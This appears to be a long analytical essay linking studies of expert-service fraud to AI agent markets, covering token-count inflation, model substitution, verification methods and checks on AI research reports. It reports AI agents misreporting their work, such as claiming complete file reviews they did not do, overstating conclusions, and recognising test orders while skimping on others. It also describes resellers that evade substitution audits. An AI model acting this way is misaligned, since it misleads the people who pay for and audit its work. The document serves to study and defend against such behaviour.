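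Researchers can't plant a fault in a patient, so Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, looked for a person whose condition experts could agree on. They sent more than 6,000 emails and found a man in his twenties with slight decay in the enamel between two teeth. Four dentists examined him independently and all concluded that he needed no filling, in line with the Swiss treatment guidelines, and that the case was simple enough to leave little room for error. He then took the same X-ray to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich and asked each for a diagnosis, a recommendation and a cost estimate.

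Researchers can check taxi rides without a panel of experts. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013), testers made 348 trips on 16 routes in Athens. They travelled in groups of three, taking separate taxis from the same stand to the same destination a minute or two apart, and each tester carried a hidden satellite logger. The researchers measured detours against the shortest of the three trips. They could also calculate the correct fare from the recorded route, because the Greek state sets the tariff.

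It is also easier to tell fraud from incompetence in a taxi ride than in most services. The 2011 draft of the taxi paper contrasts taxi rides with car repair, where a mechanic may miss a fault because he is careless or replace a part because he is cautious. Henry Schneider faced this problem in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (2012), for which undercover researchers took a test vehicle to garages. They found all three kinds of fraud, including failure to fix urgent defects. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer put the share of unnecessary repairs at more than half. But Schneider could not rule out that some of the mechanics were incompetent rather than dishonest.

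It is also unclear whether the dentists were dishonest or mistaken. Fifty of the 180, or 28%, recommended at least one filling, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs. They proposed between one and six fillings each and together named at least 13 different teeth. Their estimates should have been more alike if they had all seen the harmless spot and decided to charge for it. The disagreement suggests that some of them misread the X-ray, regardless of how difficult the reference dentists thought it was.

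### Buyers who seem not to know

The Athens testers played three roles. The "local" named the destination in Greek. The "non-local" also spoke Greek but added that he did not know the city. The "foreigner" said the same in English, which suggested he did not know the Greek tariff either.

Taxi drivers cheated passengers on whatever they seemed not to know, whether the route or the tariff. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that drivers took foreigners and out-of-town Greeks on detours about twice as long as those for locals. They overcharged 23% of the foreigners but only 6% of the Greeks, for instance by applying the wrong tariff or inventing surcharges. Overcharging added about 3 euros, or a quarter of the fare, while detours added less than 1 euro on average. Kerschbamer and Sutter concede that some drivers may have overcharged foreigners because they were foreign,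 and the experiment cannot distinguish this from overcharging them because they didn't know the tariff.

In the 2011 draft, which covered 174 rides, passengers who looked wealthier because they wore suits seemed to suffer more fraud than passengers with backpacks. The effect disappeared when the published paper doubled the number of rides.

Knowing more helps a buyer only if the knowledge applies to their case. Gottschalk and colleagues cite experiments by Currie and colleagues in Chinese hospitals, where test patients complained of flu-like symptoms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 39% of patients who revealed that they knew antibiotics were often inappropriate, and to 64% of those who didn't. That knowledge applied to any patient with these symptoms. The Zurich patient gave a weaker signal. In half of his visits, he mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists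 give free advice and was waiting for the answer. The dentists recommended fillings about as often as in his other visits.

Even a correct diagnosis may not protect a customer. In Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter's *Credence Goods Markets and the Informational Value of New Media* (2019), customers told computer repair shops what they believed was wrong after looking it up online. Those who were right paid no less than customers who offered no diagnosis, while those who were wrong paid more than twice as much. A shop can accept a wrong diagnosis, do the useless repair the customer asked for, and then do the one that was needed.

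A buyer agent faces the same risk because it has to write a specification. If it asks for a six-scenario cash-flow model of a foundry whose parent guarantees all its debts, a vendor agent can deliver that model and charge for it. The buyer would do better to describe the decision its principal faces and let the vendor choose the method, although this reveals how little the buyer knows. It can at least avoid volunteering its ignorance, as the Athens tester did, and ask questions an informed buyer would ask, such as whether the vendor has traced loans to related companies.

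### When someone else pays

In an experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, testers told half of the Austrian computer repair shops that an insurer would cover the repair. Those shops charged 80% more than the others, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer attribute most of the fraud to overcharging for working time and some to replacing parts unnecessarily. When the researchers asked 15 repair shops why insured customers pay more, most chose the answer that these customers care less about the cost because a third party pays.

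In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) had testers take 256 taxi rides in Athens. The testers always said that they did not know the city and asked for a receipt. The only difference was that in half of the rides they added that their employer would reimburse them. Those passengers were about 13% more likely to pay too much. In the published version, which covers 400 rides, the figure is 17%, and the average fare was 7% higher, as Quartz reported.

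The drivers did not take the reimbursed passengers on longer detours, probably because a detour wastes time that an employer can't reimburse. This gives passengers a reason to complain that they don't have when the fare is inflated and their employer pays it.

In Lu's experiment in Chinese hospitals, which Gottschalk and colleagues summarize, doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients only when they earned a commission on the drugs. This is evidence against the explanation that experts recommend more to insured customers out of kindness, knowing the insurer will pay. Commissions also do harm when customers pay for themselves. In an Indian study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, life insurance agents recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time, and they favored the policies that earned them higher commissions.

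A laboratory experiment suggests that insurance also has a benefit. In *Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023), 576 participants traded in a market where sellers could not always be sure of the diagnosis. When buyers were insured, sellers spent less on diagnosis and provided the right service less often. But insured buyers traded so much more that the market as a whole did better.

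A buyer agent is like the reimbursed passenger in that it always spends someone else's money. Unlike a passenger on a detour, it doesn't even lose time it values when the vendor does unnecessary work. A vendor agent needs no hint that someone else is paying, because its customer is software. Whether the buyer agent resists overcharging depends on its principal's instructions. An agent with a fixed budget and no reward for saving has about as much reason to question a bill as the Athens passenger. An agent that must justify each purchase against two other offers has more reason, and a vendor that expects the comparison has less to gain from padding its price.

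### Empty appointment books

The Zurich study supports the theoretical case for choosing an expert with a long queue. Gottschalk and colleagues recorded the patient's wait for the next free appointment, which averaged about nine working days. Each additional day of waiting lowered the chance of an unnecessary filling by more than one percentage point. Neither the number of other dentists nearby nor the practice's price level made a difference. Gottschalk and colleagues reason that a dentist with open appointments gains from any filling that earns even a small profit.

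The link to waiting times is only a correlation. Patients may avoid bad dentists, so poor judgment could explain both the short queues and the unnecessary fillings. Swiss law requires dentists to display their price level, but only 39% of the practices did so, and those practices recommended fewer unnecessary fillings. This is also only a correlation. Dentists who follow one rule may be more inclined to follow others, and posting a price list probably does not itself make them honest.

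Athens taxi drivers also often queued for long periods with nothing to do, because the city had about 350 taxis per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 280 in London and 210 in Berlin. A driver who finishes a trip quickly goes back to the end of the line, so he gains more from a detour than from returning promptly. A vendor agent that bills by the hour and has no other jobs waiting has much the same incentive to prolong its work.

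Financial trouble may have a similar effect. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) used data from the German automobile association's test of 134 garages. It found that 4.5% of the garages billed for a repair they had not done. This is far below the share of unnecessary repairs in Schneider's study, though that was a different kind of fraud. Billing for repairs not done was more common among garages in a poor financial position and less common among those with more competitors within ten kilometers. A buyer agent can look up the accounts of an established company, but can hardly do so when the vendor is an anonymous wallet.

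### Repeat business and ratings

Schneider had his undercover customers pose either as one-time visitors or as people who might return, and garages did not serve the potential repeat customers significantly better. Likewise, in the laboratory, buyers who could recognize a seller were undertreated as much as those who could not. A customer who may return is worth more to a seller, but one who doesn't notice bad work comes back anyway, so the seller risks little by doing it.

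Rasch and Waibel found more overcharging among garages that cared little about their reputation. But they compared different garages, and those that care less about reputation may also differ in other ways. Schneider's test is stronger because he varied the customer while the garages stayed comparable.

Repeat business can also reward experts for telling customers what they want to hear. Hubbard's *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to a vehicle emissions inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Firms that failed many cars also lost business from other customers. This discourages inspectors from inventing faults to sell repairs, but it also gives them a reason to pass cars whose exhaust harms people other than the customer.

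Research buyers have similar preferences. A purchasing manager who wants to place an order would rather hear that the foundry is sound. If her buyer agent records which vendors satisfied her and returns to them, it may select for reassuring answers, and she will find out only if a foundry fails. A safer agent would record whether an assessment contained facts it could later confirm.

Ratings from other customers gave more useful information in the German computer repair study, where good online ratings went with lower prices. But this held only for reviews that Yelp recommended as reliable. Among the reviews Yelp filtered out, positive ratings went with higher prices, so a buyer who averaged all the ratings would have mixed useful information with misleading information. Ratings of computer shops are also better informed than ratings of solvency assessments, because the customer at least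 knows whether the computer works.

### Planting faults for vendor agents

A buyer, a marketplace or an independent tester could use the same methods to examine vendor agents. For the foundry example, the tester could write accounts, loan agreements and board minutes for an invented company. In one version, the company is healthy and its parent guarantees its debts. In another, there is a note in the accounts about a loan to a sister company, and the company pledges machines under a bank contract that it has already pledged elsewhere. A vendor agent that calls the second company solvent has either undertreated the case or lacked the skill to solve it. An agent that sells a long investigation of the first company has overtreated the case.

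The documents must contain everything the vendor needs, because an agent that searches the public registers for an invented foundry will find nothing and may realize that it is being tested. Using a real foundry that failed some years ago avoids this problem, but the vendor can then look up what happened to it. For questions without a clear answer, the tester can copy the Zurich study and ask several analysts separately what a competent report must contain. The tester should drop cases on which they disagree.

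A planted case can also measure undertreatment. Gottschalk and colleagues left it out of the dental study for ethical reasons, because they would have had to withhold necessary treatment from a patient. Planted cases avoid this problem because nobody is harmed if a vendor agent overlooks an invented loan.

The Athens method of sending several passengers at once would show whether a vendor agent treats buyers differently. A tester could place the same order from three accounts, one that writes like an accountant, one that admits to knowing nothing about foundries, and one that mentions a generous budget. The tester would need several orders in each role to distinguish differences in treatment from the ordinary variation in price and thoroughness between runs of the same model. This is practical because software can place 180 small orders in an afternoon, whereas the Zurich patient had to visit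 180 dentists in person.

Repeated tests are also more likely to catch a vendor that skimps only some of the time. A vendor that skimps on one hard case in four will handle a single planted case properly 75% of the time, but it will handle ten independent planted cases properly only about 6% of the time.

The tester can announce some of the tests to distinguish low effort from inability. If a vendor agent finds the hidden loan when told it will be checked, but misses similar loans in ordinary orders, it has the skill and is saving effort. If it misses the loans in both cases, it probably can't do the work. Schneider had no such comparison for his mechanics.

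Tests will be harder to keep secret than they were in Athens. The city has 14,000 taxis, and as far as the researchers could tell, they never met the same driver twice. All copies of a vendor agent can share one memory, so a single operator may see every test order and recognize documents it has seen before. The tester would have to change names, figures and wording each time, and pay from wallets that look like those of ordinary customers. A vendor that still recognizes the tests will do well on them and can keep skimping on other orders.

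### Conscience, shame and the operator

Human experts are more honest than their incentives suggest. In a study of Athens taxis, 77% of the foreign passengers paid the correct fare for the route they took, although the driver kept every extra euro and would probably never see them again. Conscience may explain this, but drivers could also in principle lose their licenses if a passenger reported fraud, and they may have wondered which passengers would notice.

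*Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) distinguishes guilt, which a liar feels whether or not anyone finds out, from shame, which depends on what others think of him. When a customer can never check the diagnosis, only guilt restrains the expert. In the paper's laboratory experiment, about 60% of experts who saw a mild problem described it as serious, which let them ask for more money. Only 5.45% never lied, even when honesty cost them money. About 80% of customers accepted the expensive offers.

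The 5.45% is much lower than the 27% of sellers who always did the right work in the 2011 experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Most of those 27% may well have overcharged, since 88% of the buyers who could be overcharged were. It seems that more people are willing to inflate a bill than to leave a customer with an unsolved problem. If vendor agents' operators feel the same way, overcharging should be the more common fraud. However, operators have less to deter them from undertreatment than the students did. A student who undertreated a buyer knew that someone in the room had just lost 10 points, while an operator who lowers the limit on an agent's effort never learns which manufacturer lost its prepayment because of it.

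The operator's decision also applies to every customer at once. Athens has thousands of taxi drivers who each decide whether to cheat, so a stranger who takes ten taxis will meet mostly honest drivers. But a single setting can make every copy of a vendor agent skimp on its work, and if many vendors run the same model, they may also share its faults.

A model that its developer has trained to be honest could partly replace a seller's conscience by refusing to write that it checked court records when it did not. It would protect the buyer less well against an operator who allows it only two searches. The agent could truthfully report the little it had done, but a buyer who did not ask about the limits of the search would be no better off. In the 2023 experiment by Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, sellers who cared more about others also invested more in diagnosis, but a vendor agent's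 operator decides how much diagnosis to pay for.

Envy, on the other hand, should matter less than it did among the students. An operator has little reason to give a manufacturer an unnecessary investigation just because the manufacturer stands to earn more from the deal. A marketplace could also calculate and require equal markups, which the students rarely chose. Verifiability might therefore work better among agents than it did in 2011, if buyers can see what work the vendor did.

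## Proving what work was done

To check what work a vendor agent did, a buyer agent needs evidence of which model ran, how much text it generated, and which sources and tools it used. Often the only evidence is the vendor's own bill.

### Billing by the token

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, numbers or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Model providers usually charge a fixed price per token. A vendor agent that rents its model from a provider may pass this charge on to its buyer, so either the vendor or the provider can inflate the token count.

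A provider can easily inflate a token count because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. In an example from *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. The customer sees the same word and cannot tell which tokens the model produced. Competition can make this worse, because a dishonest provider can win customers by advertising a lower price per token than its rivals, then inflate its counts to make up the difference.

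Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens, and its model writes a 40,000-character report in 10,000 tokens. The correct bill is 10 cents. If the provider reports 12,000 tokens, it collects 12 cents for the same report without spending more to produce it.

A regulator could require the provider to disclose how probable each token was, so that customers can challenge improbable ways of splitting the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, under this rule, finding the longest split that still looks plausible is intractable in general, but a provider can overcharge without finding it. In their simulations with a small Llama model, a provider could overcharge by 0.28% to 11.2%, depending on how freely the settings let the model choose unlikely tokens.

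They also prove that, among prices that add up token by token, only a price linear in character counts removes the incentive to misreport. A text must have the same price however it is split into tokens, or the provider would report the most expensive split. Since one possible split is into single characters, the price of any text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If all characters have the same price, the provider charges by length, which the customer can check by counting.

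To set the new price, the provider multiplies its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. If that average is 0.25, the price is $2.50 per million characters, and the report costs 10 cents whatever token count the provider claims. But the provider's profit then varies from text to text. If generating a million tokens costs it $7, it makes 3 cents on this report. A report of the same length in Hungarian might take 16,000 tokens, which cost 11.2 cents to generate, so the provider would lose 1.2 cents. With one of the models Artola Velasco and colleagues tested, the provider would have lost money on between 6% and 8% of outputs, typically those in languages other than English.

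Charging by the character still rewards padding, since a vendor can double its bill by stretching the report to 80,000 characters. The buyer also cannot count the characters in hidden reasoning. If the price covers only the visible report, the vendor has the same reason to skimp on reasoning as under a flat fee.

### Auditing the count

Where providers still charge by the token, an auditor can look for inflated counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test that works like a series of bets. The auditor sends the provider a prompt and receives a text and a token count. The auditor then uses the model's own probabilities to estimate the average number of tokens the model would use to write that exact text, and subtracts this estimate from the reported count.

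The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the provider is over-reporting. After each reply it multiplies the stake by 1 + λ*E*, where *E* is the excess in the reported count and λ is the size of the bet. For a small Llama model, λ was 0.07, so a two-token excess raised the stake by 14% and a two-token shortfall lowered it by 14%.

If the provider is honest, excesses and shortfalls cancel out on average, so the expected stake stays at 1 and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore accuse the provider as soon as the stake passes 20, with at most that risk of accusing an honest one. If every reply were exactly two tokens over, the stake would pass 20 after 23 replies.

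In simulations, the test detected dishonest providers within about 70 replies. It never flagged an honest one in 150 audits for each of three models. The auditor can also use old bills, so a provider gains little by becoming honest when the audit begins.

The test assumes a trusted auditor with access to the model's token probabilities. Anyone can compute these for a model with published weights (the numbers that define it), but for a closed model the provider or a regulator has to grant access. The test also assumes that the provider reports the text the model actually wrote and lies only about how the model split it into tokens. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Inflation* that audits that rely on the provider's records, including this one, are unreliable. They concluded that honest billing requires evidence the provider does not control.

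### Cheap models under better names

A correct token count is worth little if the tokens came from a cheaper model than the one advertised. This practice, called *model substitution*, seems to be common among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where that access comes from. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers.

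Zhang and colleagues ran an identity test on 24 model offers from three of these services, and 11 failed. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly, while the resellers' versions answered about 37% correctly. The three services were among the most popular, so the failure rate may not hold for the other 14. A failed test also does not prove that a service meant to deceive buyers, and a match with another model's style only makes it more likely that that model wrote the text.

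Statistical tests can detect model substitution because models differ in how often they give particular answers. When told to pick a random number, for example, each model picks certain numbers more often than others. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on this, with five questions that each ask for a choice among options such as numbers, letters or colors. The auditor first puts each question to the official service 1,000 times and stores the frequencies of the answers. It then puts each question to the suspect service 50 times and calculates how likely the differences in frequency would be if both services ran the same model.

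The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models in the cost analysis, and the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of them. But the test compares behavior rather than weights, so a changed system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) or a different sampling setting can cause a false alarm. A reseller that recognizes the test questions can also send them to the real model and use the cheaper one for all other requests.

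Mixing the two models makes detection harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined providers that secretly use a *quantized* model, which stores its weights at lower precision to save memory and computing time. One standard test did no better than chance when the quantized version wrote a fifth of the replies. Classifiers trained to recognize a model's style could not distinguish quantized models from the originals. The buyer may lose little from this substitution, though. On a broad knowledge test, one large Llama model scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when quantized.

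Sending some orders to a much weaker model does more harm and is easier to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), a test by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, runs the advertised model on each reply and calculates how improbable the text is under that model. Honest providers use different settings, which can shift the scores of all replies together, so the test corrects for a common shift and counts the replies that still look improbable. With 200 requests and less than 16 cents in fees, it caught providers that substituted 10% of replies at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions, and no honest provider faced a false-alarm rate above 7%. In one condition, however, it never caught a provider that used the previous release of the same model for 10% of replies. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models.

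These tests work better for a vendor or marketplace checking its model supplier than for a buyer agent checking a vendor. A research vendor's own instructions, search tools and editing all change the text, and the tests cannot distinguish those changes from the ones a substituted model would cause. The buyer would also have to pay $500 for 250 test orders at a flat price of $2 each.

### Four stronger kinds of evidence

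A buyer agent that wants better evidence than a bill or a statistical test has four main options.

| Evidence | What it proves | Added cost at present | Whom the buyer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log | Who issued the record, and that nobody changed it later | Almost none | Whoever signed each entry |
| Trusted hardware | Which program started on the machine | Usually a few percent of computing capacity | The chip maker, and whoever inspected the program |
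| Cryptographic proof | That a given model produced this text from this prompt | Dozens of times the original computation | The designers of the proof system |
| Re-execution | That someone else gets the same result | At least one more run | At least one honest party that has the model |

### Signed logs

A vendor agent can log every search, document and model call, and sign the log with a secret key. It can also send the buyer a *commitment*, a short fingerprint computed from the whole log. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the vendor cannot change the data after committing to it, but can later reveal chosen parts and prove that they match the fingerprint. If the foundry fails six months later, the buyer agent can ask for the entries on court records, and the vendor cannot add a search it never made to the log.

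Commitments take little time to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to all the intermediate values of a language model's computation took 5.8 milliseconds. But a vendor can also fabricate the log on the day of the order and commit to the fabricated version.

Entries signed by someone other than the vendor are stronger evidence. If a company register signs the documents it sends out, the vendor can show that it obtained the foundry's list of pledged machines, but not that its model read the whole list. Such receipts also don't prove the model's own computation, which is the largest expense.

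### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the processor produces an attestation, which is a fingerprint of the program signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a customer can verify one attestation from the main processor and another from the graphics chip that runs the model, and the graphics chip releases its encryption keys only after these checks succeed.

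The slowdown is small when the hardware is busy. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model in this mode and lost 3% of throughput with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with a single request. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% for a model of that size and near zero for one with 70 billion parameters. In tests in *EnclaveX* (2026), the attestation itself did not slow the model further.

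An attestation can cover the whole agent program as well as the model, which is its most useful feature for research. If the limit on searches is part of that program, an operator who lowers it from two hundred to two changes the fingerprint. The buyer agent would notice the change, but it could not tell from the fingerprint what the program does. Someone has to publish or inspect the program and the model's weights and confirm which fingerprint belongs to them.

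The buyer also has to trust the chip maker and the design of the sealed area. If the vendor's program sends its questions to a closed model at another company, the vendor's hardware can attest that it sent them, but not which model answered. The model provider would have to attest to that, and Cai and colleagues consider the main obstacle to be whether providers are willing to do so.

### Cryptographic proofs

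With a cryptographic proof, the buyer does not need to trust the machine that runs the model. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, runs the model, and attaches a proof that the committed weights produced this text from this prompt. A false proof has a negligible chance of passing the check.

Such proofs used to be impractical for large models. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needed almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a proof of a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model that took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip and cost 6.4 cents. Proving a request takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At the same rate, proving an investigation that used a million tokens would cost about $16, and more if the model had to keep long documents in its context.

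The provider has to serve a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers, because ordinary model arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on the software and on what else the machine is processing. Solberg found that this version's most likely next token matched the original's 86% of the time. For two other models, the whole-number version scored within two percentage points of the original on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The proofs also leak information about the weights, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

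Solberg describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret and handles a model with 400 billion parameters. However, each proof covers at most 1,024 tokens of context and by default checks only one token of the reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to let customers of closed models verify the model, its precision, its hidden instructions and the amount of reasoning they paid for, without changing how providers run their models. This work is at an early stage, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

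A buyer agent cannot yet routinely get proof that a leading closed model carried out a long investigation. Even if it could, the proof would cover only what the model did with the documents it received, so the vendor could still give the model outdated accounts.

### Running the work again

The buyer can also pay someone else to repeat the computation. Xia and colleagues note that when several providers run the same job and a referee settles disagreements, only one of them has to be honest. But that provider needs a copy of the model, so this works for open models or among companies that all have access to a closed one.

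A rerun that differs from the original doesn't prove cheating unless both parties use software that makes the results reproducible. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several providers of the same open models and set the models to choose the most probable token at every step, but the answers never exactly matched the researchers' own local runs. A less resource-intensive variant stores fingerprints of the model's intermediate values and accepts small deviations, which gives statistical evidence instead of an exact match.

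An agent's investigation is also hard to check because web pages and registers change. The second party has to work from saved copies of everything the first agent received, and trust that those copies are genuine. If it searches again instead, it produces a second opinion on the foundry rather than a check on the first agent's work.

For most research purchases today, trusted hardware combined with documents signed by their source gives the most evidence for the money. Commitments cost so little that a buyer agent could require them on every order.

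### Proven work can be unnecessary or wrong

Suppose a vendor agent proves that it ran the promised model for a million tokens, opened two hundred documents and searched every court register. The principal needed none of this work if a large parent company guarantees the foundry's debts. The proof rules out overcharging, but it also helps the vendor justify its bill for overtreatment. Even when the buyer can see exactly what work was done, the vendor has a reason to choose the wrong service if the markups differ, as they usually did in the 2011 laboratory experiment.

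Evidence of work is better at exposing what a vendor left out than at showing that the work was done correctly. If the report states that the court records were clean but a complete log shows no request to the court register, the statement has no basis. If the log does show the request, the model may still have misread the answer, so the buyer agent has to check the report's content separately. When GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed test runs as a finding, the runs had taken place, so a cryptographic proof of each run would have been valid.

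The sources can also be wrong. If the foundry kept the loan to its sister company out of every document the vendor opened, the manufacturer will still lose its prepayment, even though the log is complete and the proof is valid.

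## What the buyer agent can check for itself

Proof that the vendor did the work doesn't show that the report is right, so the buyer agent also has to check the report itself. This can range from opening a few links to paying another vendor to do the same investigation. Which checks are worth doing depends on the defects that AI research reports usually have.

### What goes wrong in AI research reports

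*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial research agents from 2025 by having them write reports on 25 large American companies and comparing each claim with its cited source. In reports that followed one professional firm's format, the sources supported between 53% and 86% of the claims, depending on the agent. Between 11% and 34% of the claims did not appear in the cited source. The remaining claims had links that were too general, led to pages whose content changes, or did not open.

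A citation can look sound without supporting the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models. For models from the three leading American developers, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences that cited it. The test was strict, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a lower failure rate in biomedical research. Almost every cited paper existed, but 15.9% of those that existed did not support the claim.

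Longer searches made agents' citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's tool calls, such as searches and page visits, from 2 to 150. The share of sentences supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked. So a deep investigation may need more checking than a light search.

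Numbers are more reliable when the agent produced the data itself. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), raters checked 618 numbers in five AI-written papers and found one wrong. They more often found sentences that claimed more than the study had tested. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) likewise counted 625 cases of overclaiming and 125 of invented results when eight models attempted 100 research tasks.

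Newer models still overstate their conclusions. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had one agent search a report's sources for evidence supporting each main conclusion and another search for evidence against it. A third model then judged whether the conclusion was too strong. Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on every set of questions. The rate was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A solvency report with this defect might describe the foundry's March cash balance as strong and leave out the loan due in June.

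Agents also misreport how much they read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models sets of files to review, each small enough for the model to read at once. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

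### Which defects a cheap check finds

| Defect | Cheapest check that finds it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dead or invented source | Open the link | Almost nothing |
| Unread document presented as read | Compare the report with the vendor's log | Almost nothing, if the log is reliable |
| Source that does not support the claim | Have a small model compare the two | One short model call per claim |
| Overstated conclusion | Search all the sources for contrary evidence | Many model calls per conclusion |
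| Missing fact | Ask about a fact the buyer already knows, or repeat the investigation | From almost nothing to the full price |

The buyer doesn't need an expensive model to compare a claim with its source. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 624 claim-source pairs, many of which contained deliberate errors. The models were statistically indistinguishable at judging whether a source supported a claim, although Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 23 times as much per decision as GPT-5-mini. Some tended to accept bad citations and others to reject good ones, so a buyer agent should test its checker on examples of both.

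In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) argue that the most laborious part of checking a report is tracing each sentence to the passage that supports it. A buyer agent can have the vendor do this work by requiring an exact quotation with every claim. It can then find the quotation with a text search and focus on whether the quotation supports the claim.

### Splitting the order into testable parts

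The buyer agent can make checking easier before it orders anything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "contract-first decomposition", in which a buyer hands over a task only if it can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, the buyer splits the task into smaller ones until it can verify each result. This works well for software, where each part can have an automated test.

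For the foundry, the buyer agent could order the latest accounts, the register entries for pledged machines, a list of court cases and a list of loans to related companies as separate tasks. It could compare the first three with official documents and calculate the financial ratios itself. Shorter tasks may also produce better-supported answers, judging by the results when Onweller and colleagues allowed more tool calls.

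However, the principal wants to know whether the foundry will survive until it delivers the castings. No register contains the answer, so someone has to weigh the foundry's loans against its order book and its parent company's promises. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and Wang, 2026) traced errors through multi-agent research systems. Agents that summarized a single document made few mistakes, but almost all the others made many. In one system, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports originated with the agent that coordinated the others. Splitting an order therefore makes it easier to test the work that is already the most reliable.

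The buyer also has to know which parts to order. If its list omits loans to sister companies, the buyer will miss the trouble even if every answer is correct. Drawing up the right list means diagnosing the problem, which is part of what the buyer needed the vendor to do. Tomašev and colleagues classify open-ended research as hard to verify and say it requires either a trusted vendor or expensive oversight. They add that for small tasks, the cost of negotiating and verifying may exceed the value of the work.

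### Checking a sample of claims

The buyer agent can check a random sample of the claims instead of all of them. If 10% of the claims are false, each check has a 90% chance of picking a true one, so the chance that *n* checks find no false claims is 0.9 to the power of *n*. Ten checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one false claim, and 22 checks have a 90% chance.

This assumes that the checker recognizes every false claim it checks. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) cites a study in which the best AI reviewer found 71.6% of the errors planted in research papers. With a checker of that quality, 22 checks would have an 80% chance of success, and the buyer would need 31 to reach 90%.

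If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, 22 checks of a flawless report will produce at least one false alarm 68% of the time. Careful vendors also make some mistakes, so the buyer agent should not refuse to pay because of a single false claim. Suppose 5% of a careful vendor's claims are false, compared with 25% of a careless vendor's. If the buyer checks 20 claims and withholds payment when three or more are false, it will punish the careful vendor 8% of the time and the careless one 91%.

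Thorough checks can cost more than the report. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks claims against the wider literature as well as the cited source. It was right 83.4% of the time and cost $1.16 per claim. When it checked related claims in groups of ten, the cost fell to 21 cents per claim and accuracy fell to 76.3%. Checking 22 claims would therefore cost $25.52 individually or $4.62 in groups, while a complete answer from Claude Fable 5.2 in the *Agent Money Benchmark* cost $2.21 on average.

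A buyer agent can use disagreement between two cheap checkers to decide which claims to send to an expensive one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert's review of 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted. The expert found errors in 27.3% of the claims that a second AI judge disputed and in 2.2% of the others. At those rates, eight disputed claims would have a 92% chance of including at least one error, while the buyer would have to check 104 undisputed claims to reach a 90% chance. These rates are rough because the expert found only five errors.

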